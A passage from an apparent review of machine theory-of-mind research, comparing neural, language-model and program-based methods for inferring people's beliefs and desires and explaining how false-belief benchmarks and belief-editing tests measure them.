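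Drivers can also appear to dislike a route when they simply don't know about it. Suppose a new tunnel saves four minutes, but only half of the drivers have heard of it. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward of −1 per minute of travel, drivers who know about the tunnel take it 98% of the time and the others never do, so 49% of all trips go through it. An observer who assumes that everyone knows about the tunnel will conclude that drivers dislike it enough to cancel out the four minutes saved. A program that uses this inferred preference won't recommend the tunnel to the drivers who would benefit from hearing about it, and observing more trips of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

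### Networks that learn to predict

Training a neural network on many actors in advance is one way to avoid solving a planning problem for each new person. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes such a network, called ToMnet, which has three parts. A character network turns an actor's past behaviour into a short list of numbers. A mental-state network does the same for what the actor has done so far in the present situation. A prediction network uses both lists to predict what the actor will do next. Training is slow, but afterwards each prediction takes a single run through the network.

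The actors were programs in grid worlds of 11 by 11 squares. In one experiment, each actor had its own preferences among four objects, and a few observations of its past moves improved ToMnet's predictions in new grids. The network had no explicit instruction to infer preferences, but when the researchers limited the character list to two numbers, actors with the same favourite object had similar pairs of numbers. In another experiment, movement was heavily penalised for a fifth of the actors. If an actor had taken a long route to an object, ToMnet predicted that the actor would seek the same object again. If the actor had gone to the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would again choose a nearby one.

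The researchers also built a version of the false-belief test. An actor saw its favourite object, went to another square as the task required, and then had to return. Sometimes the objects swapped places when it reached that square. The actor could see only two squares in each direction, while ToMnet received the whole grid. When the swap happened out of the actor's sight, ToMnet correctly predicted that the actor would go back to the object's old place. It made similar predictions even when its training included no swaps.

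This result is impressive, but it doesn't show how the network makes the prediction. The network may keep track of what each actor has seen, or it may have learned that events more than a few squares away rarely affect an actor's next move, which would be enough for this test. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that the network's predictions changed gradually with distance, whereas the actor's view had a sharp edge.

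To get explicit statements about beliefs, Rabinowitz et al. trained the actors to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. They doubt that this method would scale in its present form, because it requires access to others' beliefs during training and no network could predict a person's beliefs about everything.

Jara-Ettinger objects to the amount of training deep networks need. He says the best one at the time required 32 million examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled examples a day. This counts against such networks as a theory of how children learn. It matters less to engineers, who can simulate millions of examples, provided the simulated actors think enough like people.

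*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) makes beliefs and desires explicit parts of the network. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places in six categories, such as food or classes. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and believes that some places are closed, although all are open. She chooses a category, then a place in it that she thinks is open, and walks there by nearly the shortest route.

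The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten earlier walks and her beliefs from those walks and five recent ones. If she used to visit a café but has stopped, she may think it has closed. The network then predicts her destination using only these estimates and her present walk so far. The researchers trained it on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, labelled with the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences.

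Halfway through a walk, the network named the right destination 36% of the time. A Bayesian planner with a good model of how the pedestrians move managed 35%, and guessing would be right about 4% of the time. By the end of the walk, the planner reached 93% and the network only 56%, partly because the network averages over all the steps and so gives little weight to the last one. Basing predictions on explicit estimates of beliefs and preferences did seem to help with unfamiliar combinations of false beliefs. On complete walks by familiar pedestrians, the network scored 52%, compared with 44% for a similar network that learned from the same answers but didn't have to use those estimates for its predictions.

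The network's inferences about beliefs were much less accurate. It classified 76% of the places correctly as believed open or believed closed. But no pedestrian thought that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so a program that always answered "open" would be right at least 79% of the time. Doering and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that rewards finding the closed places without too many false alarms. On that measure the network scored 33%, while always answering "open" scores 0. Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point.

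### Language models that suggest the explanations

Jara-Ettinger suggested combining the two approaches by using a fast network to propose mental states and a planner to check them. Language models are now good candidates for proposing mental states, because their training text describes far more desires than a researcher could list.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to list the actor's possible preferences. At each step, the model estimates, from the actor's point of view, how probable each action would be under each preference. After the actor moves, an ordinary calculation with Bayes' rule updates the probability of each preference.

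The researchers tested the combined method on a variant of the food-truck scenario from Baker and colleagues. A diner who can see an open Chinese restaurant walks on, passes an open Mexican one, finds a Japanese one closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. The obvious explanation is that he likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o had produced 20 hypotheses, including this one, and each started with a probability of 5%. The combined method raised the probability of this explanation to 48%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for the probabilities, it gave this explanation only 1%, and when they asked it to reason step by step, it gave 12%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still turned back, the combined method sensibly gave this explanation only 0.3%.

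The language model was given all the hypotheses in each case, so its difficulty was in weighing them. Separating the steps helped a lot, but the answer still depends on the probabilities that the language model supplies in place of a planner's. For Maya's three steps towards the left café, a planner with $\beta = 1$ favours the left café over the right one by about 400 to 1. If a language model estimates that she would take each step with a probability of 0.6 if she wanted the left café and 0.4 if she wanted the right one, Bayes' rule gives only 3.4 to 1. With estimates of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives almost a million to 1. The calculation is correct each time, but it can't show which estimates are reasonable or recover an explanation that the language model didn't think of.

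AutoToM, another method from 2025, uses language models to generate hypotheses about an actor's beliefs as well as goals and desires, then applies inverse planning. It still needs a fixed set of possible actions, which is easier to provide for a game than for people on a street.

A language model can also do the whole inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, apply one to records of real Amazon shopping sessions. For each click, the model first reconstructs what else the shopper could have chosen on the page. It then generates several explanations of the choice, and later combines the explanations into a profile of the shopper. The method has no explicit likelihoods and doesn't calculate probabilities by Bayes' rule.

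The researchers could compare the profiles with personality tests, surveys and interviews. In tasks such as predicting shoppers' attitudes, the inferred profiles did as well as or better than profiles based on the interviews. This is useful evidence from real people, which the grid worlds can't provide. However, Chen and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean statements about a shopper's preferences, traits or intentions. A shopper may choose an air freshener because she wrongly thinks it has no perfume, and a personality test can't show whether the method detected that mistake.

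### Programs instead of desires

Sometimes an observer can predict people without considering their minds. If someone is waiting at a crossing, we expect her to walk when the light turns green, whatever her reason for crossing. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents behaviour as short computer programs. The paper cites evidence that people, too, often see others as following a script.

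Their method, called ROTE, gives a language model a record of what an actor saw and did, and asks it for many Python programs that could have produced the behaviour. The method favours short programs and weighs them by how well they fit. If a program predicts an action, that action gets a probability of $1 - \varepsilon$, and the other actions share the remaining $\varepsilon$. With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a correct prediction counts for 0.9 and a wrong one for 0.025. A program that fits all of ten steps is therefore favoured over one that fits eight by

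$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.025}\right)^{2} \approx 1{,}300 \text{ to } 1$$

The method then runs the best programs to predict the next action, giving more influence to those with more weight. Running a few lines of code takes much less computation than planning for every possible goal.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where actors move coloured blocks, and in a simulated household where a robot helps with chores. They report it was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, which included AutoToM. In the grid world, the researchers had written ten small programs to control the actors, which favours a method that looks for programs. But ROTE also beat the alternatives on recorded human behaviour, and predicted it about as accurately as other people did.

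A program may express a desire, such as "Find the nearest open café and walk there," and this program could predict Maya's route on streets she has never visited. "At three o'clock, turn left and take three steps" fits her ordinary afternoons equally well but can't predict what she will do when the café closes. ROTE selects for short programs that fit the recorded steps, and it has no rule that people act on what they believe. It therefore models habits well, whereas planning models tend to misclassify them as desires. But it is less reliable at predicting what Maya will do when she learns something new.

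| Work | What replaces planning for each hypothesis | Does it infer desires? | Does it infer beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | a network trained on many actors | only within an unlabelled list of numbers | explicitly only if the actors' reports are available for training |
| Doering and colleagues | a network trained on known mental states | yes | yes, but not accurately |
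| Gelpí and colleagues | a language model's estimates of each action's probability | yes | mainly from what the actor has been able to see |
| Chen and colleagues | a language model's explanations of each choice | yes | not separately from preferences and traits |
| Jha and colleagues | short programs | only if a program contains a goal | only if a program keeps track of what the actor has seen |

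### What the usual tests measure

Researchers often give language models written false-belief stories. Early reports found that some models did about as well as people, but Gelpí and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which small changes to the stories made correct answers much less common. Suppose someone moves a boy's chocolate from one cupboard to another while he is out, but both cupboards have glass doors and he is looking through them when asked where the chocolate is. He should name the new cupboard. A program that always names the original place gets every standard story right and every story of this kind wrong. Scores on the standard stories alone therefore can't show whether a program considers what the boy can see.

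Other question sets are harder, and some add video of a person moving around a home. Doering and colleagues cite several studies from 2022 to 2024 in which language models were less accurate than people. Language models have since improved so much that these scores are a poor guide to what a 2026 model can do. A high score is as hard to interpret as before, though, because a newer model may have learned more shortcuts as well as more about minds.

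The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, published in 2021, adapts experiments on infants, so it tests programs without asking them questions. A program watches several videos of a shape moving around a grid, followed by two possible endings. For example, the shape may always go to the ball on the left and never to the cube on the right. The ball and the cube then change places. In the first ending the shape goes right, taking a new path to the ball, and in the second it goes left as before, which now leads to the cube. The program passes if it gives the second ending, where the goal has changed, a lower probability than the first.

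This design prevents a program from passing just by expecting the same movement again. The neural networks tested in 2021 did poorly, even after thousands of training videos. A year later, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy on most of the tasks with a Bayesian model that assumes actors have lasting goals and move efficiently. The benchmark was made to test for those same assumptions, so the result shows that they suffice for these videos. A program could do well on the videos without being able to represent a false belief.

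A model's average agreement with people's judgements across very different scenes can hide a failure to predict how those judgements differ between similar scenes. The high correlation for desires in the food-truck experiment hid such a failure.

Most behaviour is routine, so accuracy at predicting the actor's behaviour can favour a model that merely captures her routine well, even though it seems a more objective measure. Suppose Maya's usual café closes without warning on one day in 50. A model that represents her beliefs predicts her correctly on 88% of all days. Another model captures her routine better and is right on 91% of ordinary days, but is always wrong when the café has closed. Its overall accuracy is $0.98 \times 91\% \approx 89\%$, so it ranks higher, although the first model is better if the purpose is to help Maya when something goes wrong.

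### Changing what the person knows

A stronger test would change Maya's information separately from the world. Suppose that three programs have learned from her ordinary afternoons. One keeps track of what she believes, another assumes that she always knows which cafés are open, and the third repeats her routine. They make different predictions about which way she will turn:

| What happens | Tracks her beliefs | Assumes she knows the facts | Repeats her routine |
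|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | left | left | left |
| The left café closes and she doesn't hear | left | right | left |
| The left café closes and she hears | right | right | left |
| The left café is open, but she hears that it has closed | right | left | left |

An ordinary test set consists almost entirely of days like the first row. The second row is a false-belief test, but a program that predicts her usual routine passes it too. Only the last row distinguishes the first program from both of the others. The experimenter should also change one of Maya's desires without changing her beliefs, for example by bringing her a coffee at half past two. A program that separates her desires from her beliefs should predict that she will stay at her desk, without inferring that she thinks the café is closed.

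When a test edits a network's estimate of someone's beliefs, the size of the resulting change in its predictions matters as well as the direction. Doering and colleagues edited their network's estimate of what a pedestrian believed, marking her destination as closed halfway through her walk. The predicted probability that she was going there fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The fall was statistically clear for the new pedestrians. But nobody in this simulation sets out for a place she thinks is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. Editing the estimate of desires worked much better, moving 14 to 34 percentage points of probability to the new category.

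Another test compared the edited network with a simulated pedestrian who had the same change of mind. The network ranked the pedestrian's new destination first in 6 to 22% of cases and in its top five in 33 to 47%. This test is harder than checking only how the network responds to the edit, because the network can respond sensibly and still be wrong about what the pedestrian would do.

Researchers can't set a real pedestrian's beliefs, or look them up afterwards to check what a program inferred. Doering and colleagues suggest testing programs on disruptions with known announcement times. Suppose a metro station closes at eight o'clock and the operator announces it at nine. A program that tracks beliefs should predict that people will keep arriving until nine, and that after that those who know about the announcement will go elsewhere while those who missed it keep coming. A program that assumes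 everyone knows about the closure will predict that people stop coming at eight.

A strike called off at the last minute would be even more informative, because it resembles the last row of the table. The trains run as usual, but people who heard about the strike but not that it was cancelled stay away. An observer who recorded only the trains and the passengers might conclude that these people had lost interest in travelling. A program that had learned their habits in an ordinary month and knew which messages each of them had received should be able to predict who would stay at home and return the next day.
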